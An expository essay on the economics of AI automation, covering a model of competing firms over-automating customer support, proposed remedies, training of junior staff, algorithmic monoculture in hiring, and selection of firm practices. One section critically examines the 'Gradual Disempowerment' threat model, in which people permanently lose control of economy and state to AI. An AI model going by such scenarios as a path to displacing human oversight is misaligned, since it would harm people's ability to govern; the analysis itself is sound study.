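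In a coordination failure, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, people are stuck in a bad equilibrium although a better one is available. Suppose guests avoid the first hotel to replace its staff but stop caring once every hotel has done so. The +0.25 in the table might then become −0.05. A firm would now want to keep its staff if every other firm kept theirs, and to automate if every other firm automated. If all ten firms had automated, they could solve the problem by agreeing to bring back their staff, because none would gain by breaking the agreement.

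In the original table, a meeting achieves nothing, because a manager who believes the other nine will keep their promises still earns 0.25 more per position by breaking their own. An agreement would need a way to punish firms that break it.

The claim that nobody wants the outcome covers only the operators, because Falk and Tsoukalas model no one else and treat AI as something bought from outside the sector at a given price. In the seven-firm example, operators pay AI suppliers 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195 per original position, compared with 0.105 if they restrained themselves. The trap therefore brings vendors and model builders 86 per cent more revenue than restraint would. They don't need to do anything to keep the operators in it, so their gain doesn't make them its designers, but it would give them a reason to oppose any policy that let the operators out.

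### Which remedies work

Falk and Tsoukalas test six remedies. Their formulas give the rates below for the seven firms. The sizes of the retraining programme and the coalition are illustrative.

| Remedy | Share firms automate | Jointly best share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Tax of 0.30 per automated position | 35% | 35% |
| Retraining that doubles recovered income to 60% | 67% | 50% |
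| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% |
| Basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Six of the seven firms agree to restrain themselves | 40% for members, 65% for the seventh | 35% |

The automation tax works because it charges each firm for the loss it imposes on its rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/*N*), which is 0.30 here. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Cecil Pigou. A firm now weighs a saving of 0.7 against 0.05 in its own lost sales and 0.30 in tax, and stops automating at 35 per cent.

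Firms might still resist the tax. Each would pay 0.105 per position, which would leave its owners 0.044 below their level without automation, whereas in the trap they were 0.016 above it. They come out ahead only if the government refunds enough of the revenue, and a full and equal refund would put them 0.061 above that level. But money refunded to firms can't go to the displaced workers. Falk and Tsoukalas think it more natural to spend it on those workers, through wage insurance or retraining, which would also reduce the loss of demand. In the ten-firm example the conflict disappears, because any tax above 0.25 stops automation altogether, so no firm pays it and every firm keeps its original profit.

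A tax authority would have to know how much each firm had automated, and Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and procurement records. In customer support, the unit to tax would be hard to define, since the vendor Cresta found that people and AI both took part in most conversations. A country that acted alone might also push automation abroad.

Retraining, unlike the tax, raises η, so each layoff destroys less demand. In the example, firms automate slightly more than before, but the jointly best rate rises much further, from 35 to 50 per cent. Workers' income is then 73 per cent of its starting level instead of 54.5, and the owners' gain rises from 0.016 to 0.110. Tsoukalas says in his university's press release, *New BU Research Reveals an “AI Layoff Trap”* (Business Wire), that five of the six popular fixes fail. That is too harsh on retraining, because by his own formula the gap between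 the two rates closes completely if displaced workers recover their full income. Expecting a retraining programme to achieve that may be unrealistic, but the obstacle is practical and doesn't come from the firms' incentives.

Worker equity gives employees a share of profits, some of which they spend in the sector. A firm then loses a little more when it lays people off. Even if workers received all the profits, the seven firms would still automate 61 per cent, because much of the money would be spent at rivals or outside the sector. No firm would start such a scheme voluntarily, because for each dollar it shared, workers would spend 50 cents in the sector and the firm would get back a seventh of that, about 7 cents.

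Basic income, as Falk and Tsoukalas define it, pays the same amount to people with and without jobs. It raises sales and living standards, but by the same amount whether or not a firm automates, so it doesn't affect the firm's decision. A tax on profits doesn't affect the decision either. If the government takes 30 per cent of profits, the choice that earns the firm the most before tax still earns it the most after tax.

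Bargaining between a firm and its own workers can reduce automation by making layoffs more expensive. But the owners of other firms bear most of the lost sales, and they take no part in that bargaining. Firms can bargain with each other instead, and a coalition of six would cut its members' automation to 40 per cent. The seventh firm would then earn 0.091 per position, compared with 0.061 if it joined, so each firm would rather stay out while the other six join.

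### What happens when displaced workers find better jobs

The result reverses if displaced workers end up earning more than before. Suppose η is 1.2, so a worker who earned 1 now earns 1.2. Layoffs then add to the sector's sales, and a firm that pays for automation shares the benefit with its rivals. Seven competing firms would automate 71 per cent of positions, although 80 per cent would be best for them, and the right policy would be a subsidy.

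Economists disagree about which case AI will resemble. In a debate that Fortune (2026) described in May, the investment firm a16z argued that pessimists wrongly assume a fixed amount of work. The economist Anton Korinek replied, in effect, that earlier recoveries are a poor guide, because if companies succeed in building artificial general intelligence, "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution". Falk and Tsoukalas share some of this concern. According to Business Wire, they treat over-automation as the relevant case because AI may learn new jobs faster than displaced workers can move into them.

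They also cite research that found large and lasting losses of earnings among workers displaced in earlier layoffs. This is good evidence that η was below 1 for those people, but weaker evidence about total demand, because the new jobs may go to someone else. If a former support worker takes a pay cut while a young electrician earns a good wage building data centres, the hotel may sell as many rooms as before.

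The model's result also depends on automation causing layoffs. The model treats a task and a position as the same thing, but Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests that AI may take over many tasks without taking over the jobs that contain them. If so, a firm could automate 65 per cent of its tasks while its workers' income fell by much less than 65 per cent.

The model also has only one period, so it cannot show how displacement develops over time. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) sets out a separate model with the same externality, in which displacement can feed on itself. Weak demand squeezes firms' margins, so they adopt AI faster, which weakens demand further. New tasks for people counteract this. If these tasks always appear faster than AI directly displaces labour, labour's share of income does not fall. At the other extreme, displacement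 outpaces both the new tasks and the economy's capacity to correct itself, which the paper calls an explosive regime. Which case occurs depends on these relative speeds, which the single fraction η cannot capture.

### How large the sector is

In the seven-firm example, workers spend half their income on their own sector's products (λ = 0.5). No ordinary industry gets anything like that share of its workers' pay. If λ were 0.05, the seven firms would automate 69.5 per cent when 66.5 per cent would be best for them, a gap of 3 percentage points instead of 30.

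The relevant sector could be taken to be the whole economy, where workers spend most of what they earn. Falk and Tsoukalas call their use of a single sector conservative for a related reason, which is that layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. But a wider sector also includes the people who receive the money that workers no longer get. For each automated position in the seven-firm example, AI suppliers collect 0.3 and the operator saves 0.7 before integration costs. The basic model leaves out any spending that this money finances. That omission may be reasonable for hotels, whose owners and suppliers can easily spend their money outside the sector, but it is hard to defend for a whole economy.

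Falk and Tsoukalas deal with part of this objection in an extension where owners spend some of their profits in the sector. If owners spent half, the seven firms would automate 61 per cent instead of 65, while the cooperative optimum would stay at 35, so the firms would still automate too much, but by less. The extension leaves out spending by AI suppliers, which a model of the whole economy would need to include. Richer households generally save more of each extra dollar than poorer ones, so some loss of demand could well remain, but we can't estimate how much from the seven-firm figures.

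### Lower wages, new competitors and better AI

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued in 2018 that automation pushes wages down, which makes further automation less attractive. When Falk and Tsoukalas add this effect to their model, it reduces the gap between how much firms automate and what would be best for them jointly, but does not close it. In one example, where the wage would fall by half if firms automated everything, the seven firms automate about 44 per cent, compared with a joint optimum of about 26. Wages could in principle fall far enough to end automation, but only if workers' pay came close to the price of AI.

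New firms don't solve the problem either, and their entry can even trigger automation. Suppose workers spend all their wages in the sector, integration is free, and each replacement saves a firm 0.3 but destroys 1 in sales across the sector. With three firms, each would lose a third of that 1 from its own layoffs, which is more than it saves, so none automates. With four, each would lose only a quarter, so all automate. Suppose also that each firm has 100 positions and other customers spend 1,200. Three firms would earn 400 each, while four would earn 300 each without automation but only 230 with it. If entering the market costs 250, a fourth firm stays out because its arrival would trigger automation and it would earn less than the entry cost. The prospect of automation thus protects the three incumbents from competition, and they keep their workers and their high profits.

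Better AI makes over-automation worse when the AI produces more than the worker it replaces. A firm that automates ahead of its rivals can then take some of their sales as well as cut its costs. When every firm tries this, market shares don't change, but each firm has automated more. Prices also fall, so customers get more for their money. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare, which adds up money income, understates this benefit, so a sector could be over-automated by their standard while its customers were better off.

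Nobody has calibrated the model to a real industry, and all these percentages come from illustrative inputs. Falk and Tsoukalas propose to test the model by looking for falling profits at the same time as mass layoffs, since cheaper production would normally raise profits, and they name customer support as one place to start. But an ordinary recession also lowers profits and causes layoffs, so a researcher would have to show that sales fell because of automation. Business Wire reports that detecting the effect would take more displacement than has occurred so far, which is why the paper describes a "structural vulnerability" and not a crisis already under way.

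### The essay about 2028

Fear that AI might destroy its own customer base moved financial markets a month before Falk and Tsoukalas published. In February 2026 James van Geelen, who runs the investment research firm Citrini Research, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah wrote an essay called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* credits both men, although Falk and Tsoukalas cite only Shah. The essay is written as a memo from June 2028, and its opening, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces, describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction".

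In the scenario, AI agents replace so many white-collar workers that consumer spending collapses. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay helped cause a fall in the stock market that week. The trading firm Citadel Securities soon published a rebuttal. In Lichtenberg's summary (*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, 2026), the firm charged that the real crisis was ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals.

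The economist Brian Albrecht gave a more specific objection in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*. In the essay he criticises, labour's share of income falls from 56 to 46 per cent. Albrecht points out that those ten points go to owners of capital, who spend some of the money and save the rest, which pays for investment. The large technology companies' spending on data centres is also demand. Total output therefore can't keep growing while every kind of spending falls.

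Albrecht's objection is strong against a story in which consumption collapses and the economy still grows. It is weaker against the model, where the sector's sales do fall and nobody claims that total output rises. Spending on a data centre in Texas, for example, doesn't replace lost hotel bookings in Florida. Still, the objection raises the same problem as the question of sector size. Anyone who extends the trap from one industry to the whole economy has to explain why owners and AI suppliers would not spend or invest what workers lose.

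Falk and Tsoukalas make a narrower claim than the essay does. They show how competing firms could automate too much, and they regard this as a market failure that a tax could in principle correct. According to NDTV's *AI Layoff Trap*, Tsoukalas has warned that the paper is not a prophecy that AI will crash the economy, and says the trap lies "upstream, in the incentive to automate in the first place".

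### Other reasons firms might automate too much

Firms can automate too much even if total demand never falls. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo consider jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a support worker earns $30 an hour but could produce $20 worth of work an hour in another job, and AI can do the support work for $25 an hour. The firm saves $5 an hour by automating, but society loses $5 an hour because it spends $25 on AI to free labour worth $20.

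Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi give another reason in *Inefficient Automation* (2025). Displaced workers need time to move into new work, and many cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Firms ignore this when deciding how fast to automate. Beraja and Zorzi found, in a quantitative version of their model, that the best speed of automation was considerably slower than the market's, even for a government that does not want to redistribute income.

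In both theories, unlike in the layoff trap, owners can gain from excess automation. The firm that replaces the $30 worker saves $5 an hour and has no reason to wish that its competitors would all stop. Owners who profit from over-automation may therefore want it and defend it, whereas owners in the layoff trap would vote for a tax that refunded their money. The remedies also differ. Better access to credit would help Beraja and Zorzi's displaced workers through the transition, but it would not stop a firm from replacing the $30 worker with a $25 machine.

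## How operators, vendors and model builders change one another's choices

The layoff-trap model takes the price and quality of AI as given. In practice, vendors and model builders set both, and they respond to what operators buy. Each level's output shapes the next level's choices, so one operator's purchase can affect other operators through vendors and builders.

Each firm in the hotel example considers only its own accounts. The chain installs a support system, which earns the vendor fees and gives it a record of the questions the system failed to answer. The vendor pays a model builder for the use of its model. The builder now has more to spend on its next model, and it can cut its price because more customers share its fixed costs. The vendor puts the new model into its product, which can then handle disputed bills as well as lost receipts. A second chain, which had turned down the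 old product, buys the new one.

### How strong the loop is

The importance of this loop depends on how much further adoption each round of adoption brings. Suppose 100 operators adopt AI and each pays its vendor $1 million a year, of which vendors pass 30 per cent to model builders. The builders earn an extra $30 million. If every extra $1 million leads to improvements that win over *k* more operators, the first 100 bring in 30*k*, and each round is *g* = 0.3*k* times as large as the one before. As long as *g* is below 1, the total number of adopters is

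100/(1 − *g*).

With *k* = 1, the total is 143. With *k* = 3, it is 1,000. With *k* = 4, each round is larger than the last, and the process continues until no operators are left. These figures are invented to illustrate how a loop can clearly exist and still be unimportant. Because *g* is the product of several links, one weak link is enough to make the whole loop weak.

The link from adoption to vendors' revenue is well supported, because contracts such as Sierra's charge by results. Vendors also clearly build new models into their products, as Intercom did with Claude.

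The claim that usage data leads to better models is mostly conjecture. A vendor can learn from failed conversations, but its contracts may not allow the model builder to train on them. Fin's two resolution rates in the opening section don't establish the claim, because the lower one is for a single client and the higher one is for the best results. Even if Fin did improve, the improvement could have come from Intercom's engineers.

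A more plausible way for revenue to make models better and cheaper is by covering builders' fixed costs. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano, mentions pay packages of up to $100 million for senior AI researchers. Such a salary is the same whether the resulting model serves ten hotels or ten thousand, so a builder with more customers has a lower cost per customer. But support is only one use of a general model. If programmers and lawyers pay for most of its development, it will improve at nearly the same speed whatever hotels do. The loop may therefore be strong across the whole economy but weak within any one industry.

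The last link is the growing disadvantage of not adopting AI. Garicano quotes the head of innovation at the law firm Allen & Overy, who expects firms without such AI to face "a serious competitive disadvantage". This is a forecast from someone whose job is to promote new technology, so it is weak evidence that the disadvantage already exists.

When rivals adopt AI, a firm may no longer be able to afford human staff, even if the extra cost of keeping them hasn't changed. Suppose support costs a hotel chain $6 per booking with people and $3 with AI, and the chain uses people and makes a profit of $1.50 per booking. Its rivals then adopt AI and cut their prices by $2. If the chain matches the cut, it loses 50 cents per booking with people but earns $2.50 with AI. Switching saves $3 per booking, as it did before the price cut, but now the chain can't make a profit without switching.

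### What slows it or stops it

New tasks for people can reduce worker displacement without slowing AI adoption. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sketches a career in outsourced support that runs from answering calls to handling escalations, checking quality, designing AI conversations and finally supervising operations. This is an illustration, and the paper leaves open whether employers will build such careers. However, *The AI Layoff Trap* cites research that found displacement had intensified over four decades, while the creation of new work had not always kept pace.

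Slow integration mainly affects timing. A builder can release a model in a day, but a hotel chain may need months to connect it to its booking system and decide which refunds it may approve. If *g* is 0.9, adoption grows towards 1,000 operators and passes 500 after six further rounds. That takes six years if each round lasts a year, and twelve if each lasts two, which gives workers more time to retrain and governments more time to respond.

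Customers who prefer to deal with people can stop the process before every operator has adopted AI. Suppose one guest in five will pay $4 more per booking for a hotel where a person answers the phone. No chain can charge extra for this while all five employ people, but once four have automated, the fifth can. With the prices above, it would earn $3.50 per booking by keeping its staff and $2.50 by switching to AI. This depends on guests thinking about customer support when they book, however, and many people think about it only when something has gone wrong.

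Operators can also reverse their cuts. Each one that does stops paying fees into the loop and gives other operators a reason to wait. Apple put its plan on hold while it still had its staff, which cost less than a reversal. A chain that has already let its staff go has to find people who can handle difficult calls, and most of those people learned the work on easy ones.

### Who trains the experienced staff

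Juniors in many professions do routine work in exchange for training. Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. The associate accepts lower pay in return for learning the profession. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income that paid for the training.

The economist Gary Becker had already identified a related problem: firms hesitate to teach skills that workers can take to a competitor. Suppose AI now answers the hotel chains' simple requests, so a beginner costs $20,000 more to train than they produce. Once trained, they are worth $60,000 more than their pay to whichever chain employs them. If only one trainee in four stays, a chain expects to get back $15,000 for its $20,000, so it stops training and plans to recruit from its rivals. The five chains together would have gained $40,000 from each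 trainee, but if they all stop training, they eventually run out of trained workers to recruit.

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) work out when it is still worthwhile for a senior person to train others. AI removes the simple work that trainees do in exchange for training, but it can also make them more productive once they are fully trained. Whether training remains worthwhile depends on the ratio of what a fully trained person produces with AI to what AI produces alone. If this ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI.

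A simplified version of the model shows where *e* comes from. Assume that work below AI's level earns nothing and work above it keeps its full price. A trainee whose work is worth *x* a year could leave and earn that much elsewhere for good, which is worth *x*/*r* today at an interest rate of *r*. The senior keeps what the trainee produces and pays in knowledge. To make another year worth staying for, the teaching must raise the value of leaving by *x*, so the trainee's output has to grow at the rate *r*. Taking a trainee from *a* to *b* therefore lasts ln(*b*/*a*)/*r* years. The growth in output and the discounting cancel out, and the senior's total gain in today's money is

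*a* ln(*b*/*a*)/*r*.

This is largest when *b*/*a* = *e*, so the senior does best by teaching the first 37 per cent of the job at once, for free, and selling the rest slowly. AI does no harm if its level is below that starting point, but a higher level leaves the senior with less to sell. The table uses an interest rate of 10 per cent.

| Yearly value of AI's work alone | Yearly value of a graduate's work | Years of training | Senior's gain |
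|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $100,000 | 10 | $368,000 |
| $50,000 | $100,000 | 6.9 | $347,000 |
| $80,000 | $100,000 | 2.2 | $179,000 |
| $80,000 | $250,000 | 10 | $920,000 |

If recruiting and supervising a trainee costs $200,000, training ends in the third case but thrives in the fourth, although AI does the same amount of junior work in both. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Luis Rayo describes this as a race between a rising floor and a rising ceiling.

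Counting junior jobs may not reveal how automation harms the next generation's skills. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy where beginners become as skilled as the expert they work for. Suppose the best expert, with a skill of 100, employs four beginners, and automation reduces that to two. The other two find work with an expert whose skill is 60. All four still have jobs, and total output rises because the second expert can now produce too. But the next generation's average skill is 80 instead of 100. The displaced beginners would pay to stay with the better expert, but they have no savings, can't borrow against knowledge they don't yet have, and can't accept a wage below zero.

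Automation could also save the best expert enough supervision time to run two teams and keep all four beginners. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but acknowledges that the data do not yet show what jobs affected juniors take next.

There is reasonable evidence that employers are taking on fewer beginners. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent in relative terms, while experienced workers' employment held steady. *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (Garicano, 2025) summarises research showing that firms that adopt AI reduce junior employment mainly by hiring more slowly, and that they promote more of the juniors they already have. This evidence does not show that employers are counting on competitors to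 do the training. Garicano also describes the general fall in graduate hiring as only weakly correlated with AI.

AI can also help beginners. In a study of 5,179 customer-support agents included in Garicano's summary, an AI assistant helped the least experienced most. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), which asked people whether they would use AI instead of hiring a junior, concludes that the kind of work matters more than junior status alone. A hotel chain that still hired beginners might train them faster than it used to by giving them difficult calls and an AI assistant.

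### When every firm picks the same best model

If one model is the most accurate, each operator has a reason to choose it. This can lead to "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, much as many farms may plant the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that decisions can then become worse overall, even though every firm has switched to a better tool.

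In their model of hiring, two firms rank the same candidates and, in random order, each hires the highest-ranked person still available on its list. Suppose two hotels are choosing among three candidates, one of whom is worth $10,000 more to either hotel than each of the others. A human reviewer ranks this person first half the time and last half the time. An AI system ranks them first 70 per cent of the time and last 30 per cent. Two human reviewers make their mistakes independently, but two hotels that use the AI receive the same list.

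| | Rival uses a person | Rival uses the AI |
|---|---|---|
| This hotel uses a person | Each expects $3,750 | This hotel $3,250, rival $5,250 |
| This hotel uses the AI | This hotel $5,250, rival $3,250 | Each expects $3,500 |

Using the AI is each hotel's dominant strategy, yet both would do better if both used people than if both used the AI. Two human reviewers overlook the best candidate only when both are wrong, which happens 25 per cent of the time. When both hotels use the AI, a single mistake makes both overlook the candidate, which happens 30 per cent of the time. The second hotel to switch to the AI makes its own choice more accurate but removes an independent opinion that would sometimes have identified the candidate. The hotels' combined gain is highest, at $8,500, when one uses the AI and the other a person.

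Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, some algorithm will produce this trap no matter how accurate the human reviewers are, though not every better algorithm will. In the example, the trap arises only if the AI's accuracy is between about 67 and 75 per cent. Below that range the hotels would not both adopt the AI, and above it both are better off sharing it.

Buying from different model builders may provide less variety than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies.

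The same researchers then had 20 models rate real CVs. In a simulated market where 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had picked applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable. When the simulation allowed each applicant only one job, successful applicants got jobs they liked better if all firms used one model, because the favoured candidates had more offers to choose from. Firms did best when they used the newest models, whose accuracy more than made up for their shared mistakes.

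Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten more recent models. They gave each model a vacancy and two candidates and asked whom to call back, varying names and graduation dates to signal race, sex and age. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other. The exclusion rate was 5.6 per cent for models that had learned only from general text, and 17.3 per cent after further training to make them useful assistants. Most of the increase came from greater agreement about qualifications, which employers would welcome. But the rate was 20.1 per cent for older candidates and 14.5 per cent for younger ones.

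Each test had only two candidates, so any agreement on the better one excluded the other. The 17.3 per cent figure therefore does not estimate how many people would fail to find work. The models were also small enough to run on a single chip, and larger commercial ones may behave differently. The age gap is harder to dismiss, because the researchers compared profiles that differed only in their dates.

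Economists don't agree that the overall loss is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much welfare a hiring market of this type can lose, and concludes that monoculture "seems to not pose a grave risk" to total welfare. A small total loss can still fall heavily on people whom every system rejects. In customer support, these might be guests whose accents or refund claims every hotel chain's system misunderstands, so changing hotels would not help them.

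### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning from markets to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power, simply because "individuals and institutions" follow "their local incentives". Their argument has six steps, and the way separate decisions add up supports some of them much better than others.

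The first step is that economies, states and cultures have broadly given people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will. The second is that people have steered them both deliberately, for example by voting or going on strike, and by being needed. A government that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers cannot treat them too badly. Similarly, US businesses serve consumers because consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and most consumers have money because they work.

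The claim that institutions treat people well because they need them is historical, so no model of firms' decisions can establish it. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, relies on the same comparison and says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is hard to reconcile with Saudi Arabia's heavy spending on public jobs and subsidies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. States probably serve their citizens partly because they need them, but the institutions a country has when the money arrives also matter.

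In the third step, AI removes the need for people, and institutions then serve them less well. Firms' separate decisions can explain much of the fall in the need for people. Firms compete to cut costs, AI is cheap to copy, and employers pay taxes on human labour that they don't pay on software. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes replacement more likely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that the change could begin before AI works alone, if teams of people and AI outcompete people working without AI while producing work that reflects human values less well. But the need for people disappears altogether only if AI is also better at most of the new tasks that appear, which is an assumption about technology that firms' incentives cannot justify.

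The second part of this step is weaker. Retired people do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend a lot on them, partly because they vote. So people can keep political influence after employers stop needing them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that retired people benefit from institutions that still depend on everyone else's work, and that nobody has seen a democracy where hardly anyone's work is needed. This is a fair reply, but it also means there is no direct evidence for their prediction.

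The fourth step is that AI will act on existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. Sierra, for example, can earn a fee when its agent talks a customer out of cancelling. Some of those customers would be better off leaving, and a more persuasive agent would keep more of them. Beyond the aggregation of firms' separate decisions, this step assumes only that AI becomes better than people at whatever the operator rewards.

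Another claim is that the economy, culture and the state make one another worse. Companies that profit from AI can spend their profits lobbying against limits on it, as tobacco companies did. Remedies in one area can also move the problem to another. If a government taxes AI to support displaced workers, those workers depend on the state for income while the state stops depending on them for revenue. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the most important of the three, because it is where people form the values they use to govern everything else.

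These connections are real, but they can correct decline as well as spread it. Angry voters can elect a government that restrains companies, and a strike can change what the public thinks. Decline in one area spreads and grows only if the harmful effects outweigh the corrective ones. That balance corresponds to whether *g* is above or below 1 in the loop between operators and builders, and nobody has measured it for whole societies. Lobbying also involves people who deliberately seek a particular law, so an account that includes it no longer describes only firms that take the market as given, even if none of those people wants humanity to lose control.

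In the final step, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps cannot even keep themselves alive. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as effectively irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people having lost their influence and having no realistic way to regain it. The aggregation of firms' decisions can explain how people lose influence, but a separate argument is needed to show why voters, workers or a few powerful people could never reverse the loss. The decline in beginner training could support that argument, because a society with few experienced people would find it harder to take work back from AI.

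*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios such as this one for also assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. AI companies need customers with money, reliable electricity and governments that let them build data centres. If mass unemployment caused by AI led to a collapse in sales or a political revolt, AI development might slow while people still had the votes and the skills to change course.

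## Why it may not matter which firm acts

In the layoff trap, managers weigh savings against lost sales, and each of the five hotel chains knows what it is willing to pay. Real managers often guess, copy a competitor or change nothing, but most economic models assume that firms maximise profits with full knowledge of their technology and prices. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, count this assumption among economists' "extreme rationality hypotheses".

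Selection can spread a practice through an industry even if nobody adopted it for a good reason, because the firms that happen to have it grow while the rest shrink. This is the mechanism behind what Ullmann-Margalit called functional-evolutionary explanations.

Suppose chains that own a tenth of all hotel rooms use AI for customer support because their founders liked new technology. The others rely on people out of habit, and no chain ever reconsiders. The AI chains have more profit to reinvest, so they add 12 per cent more rooms a year while the others add 2 per cent. The ratio of AI chains' rooms to other rooms starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.12/1.02 each year. After about 24 years, the AI chains own half of all rooms. If they employ 6 support workers per 1,000 rooms and the others employ 10, the industry average has fallen from 9.6 to 8, although no chain has changed its staffing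 per room.

For this to happen, firms must differ in what they do, they must keep doing it for long enough, and the difference must affect how fast they grow or whether they survive. Curren argues that invisible-hand explanations of this type are just a special class of aggregate explanation. That seems right here, since the industry average is still made up of what separate chains do. But the explanation requires evidence about growth and survival rather than about what managers wanted.

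### Alchian's travellers

The American economist Armen Alchian gave the classic statement in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He began with the difficulty of maximising profit when nobody knows what an action will bring. One investment may offer a higher average return and another a smaller risk of heavy loss. A firm can prefer one, but it makes no sense to ask which one maximises profit.

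Firms survive if they make a profit, even if it isn't the largest possible one. They need only do better than their actual competitors. Alchian compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing.

He then imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving, even though the drivers don't know. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of traffic changes without any traveller choosing a new route.

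The prediction is about the whole population of firms, not any particular firm. In Alchian's own example, wages rise and every employer says in a survey that he does not adjust his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm still ends up using less labour. By the same reasoning, a survey in which every hotel chain denied replacing anyone with AI would not rule out displacement, because chains with large support teams might be losing business to chains that never had them.

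Firms that survive can also look wiser than they are. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops once the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. A firm's long survival is therefore weak evidence of foresight unless we know how many firms started.

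Luck is also a problem for explanations by selection. If hotel chains that use AI are growing quickly, it may be because they own the best beaches. Their software would then spread with their hotels without having helped them grow, and no one could tell this from a list of successful firms that use AI.

Alchian thought that real firms imitate and experiment rather than act blindly. Firms that can't tell why a competitor succeeded will copy whatever successful firms have in common, and some copy badly and hit on something better by accident. Firms also use trial and error, but he doubted that it leads to the best result. A near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of one rock, but it might have to go down first to reach the top of the mound.

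Selection can only spread practices that some firm has tried. If no chain has given its beginners difficult calls and an AI assistant to help with them, that arrangement won't spread, however profitable it might be. A practice that has won out over its rivals may therefore not be the best one available.

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed these ideas into formal models in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their models, firms follow routines, which are settled ways of producing, hiring or setting prices. A firm keeps its routines while profits are satisfactory. When profits disappoint, it looks for better routines, either by trying ones close to its own or by copying other firms. Profitable firms expand. If wages rise, the industry moves towards methods that use less labour, because firms reject more of the labour-intensive methods they come across and firms already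 using such methods grow more slowly. On this account, a recession could speed up automation simply because more firms would be looking for better routines.

Selection can also lead firms into the layoff trap without any manager understanding it. In the version with ten firms, each firm that automates saves 0.3 per position, and all ten share the lost sales equally. A firm that has automated therefore earns 0.3 more per position than one that hasn't, however many others have automated. If firms grow when they earn more than their rivals and shrink when they earn less, automation spreads until every firm has it, even though every firm then earns less than at the start.

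### Traders who bid at random

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how little thought a market requires of its traders. They replaced human traders with computer programs in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both call out prices and a trade happens when a bid meets an offer. Every buyer had a value for the good, every seller had a cost, and the programs drew their bids and offers at random. In one version, the programs could name any price in the permitted range. In another, a budget constraint stopped buyers from bidding above their value and sellers from offering below their cost.

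The researchers measured allocative efficiency, the traders' total gain as a share of the largest total gain possible. The budget constraint was enough to bring efficiency close to 100 per cent, about what human traders achieve in similar experiments. They concluded that the efficiency came largely from the structure of the auction and not from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

A much smaller market shows how the constraint helps. One buyer values a hotel room at $100 and another at $60. One hotel can provide a room for $20 and another for $80. The largest possible gain is $80, which occurs when the $100 buyer takes the $20 room and nobody else trades. Suppose buyers and hotels meet in random pairs, buyers bid anything from zero to their value, and hotels ask anything from their cost to $100. A pair trades if the buyer's bid is at least the hotel's asking price, and otherwise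 both try again later.

| Buyer's value | Hotel's cost | Gain if they trade | Chance of a trade when they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $20 | $80 | 40% |
| $60 | $20 | $40 | 17% |
| $100 | $80 | $20 | 10% |
| $60 | $80 | −$20 | 0% |

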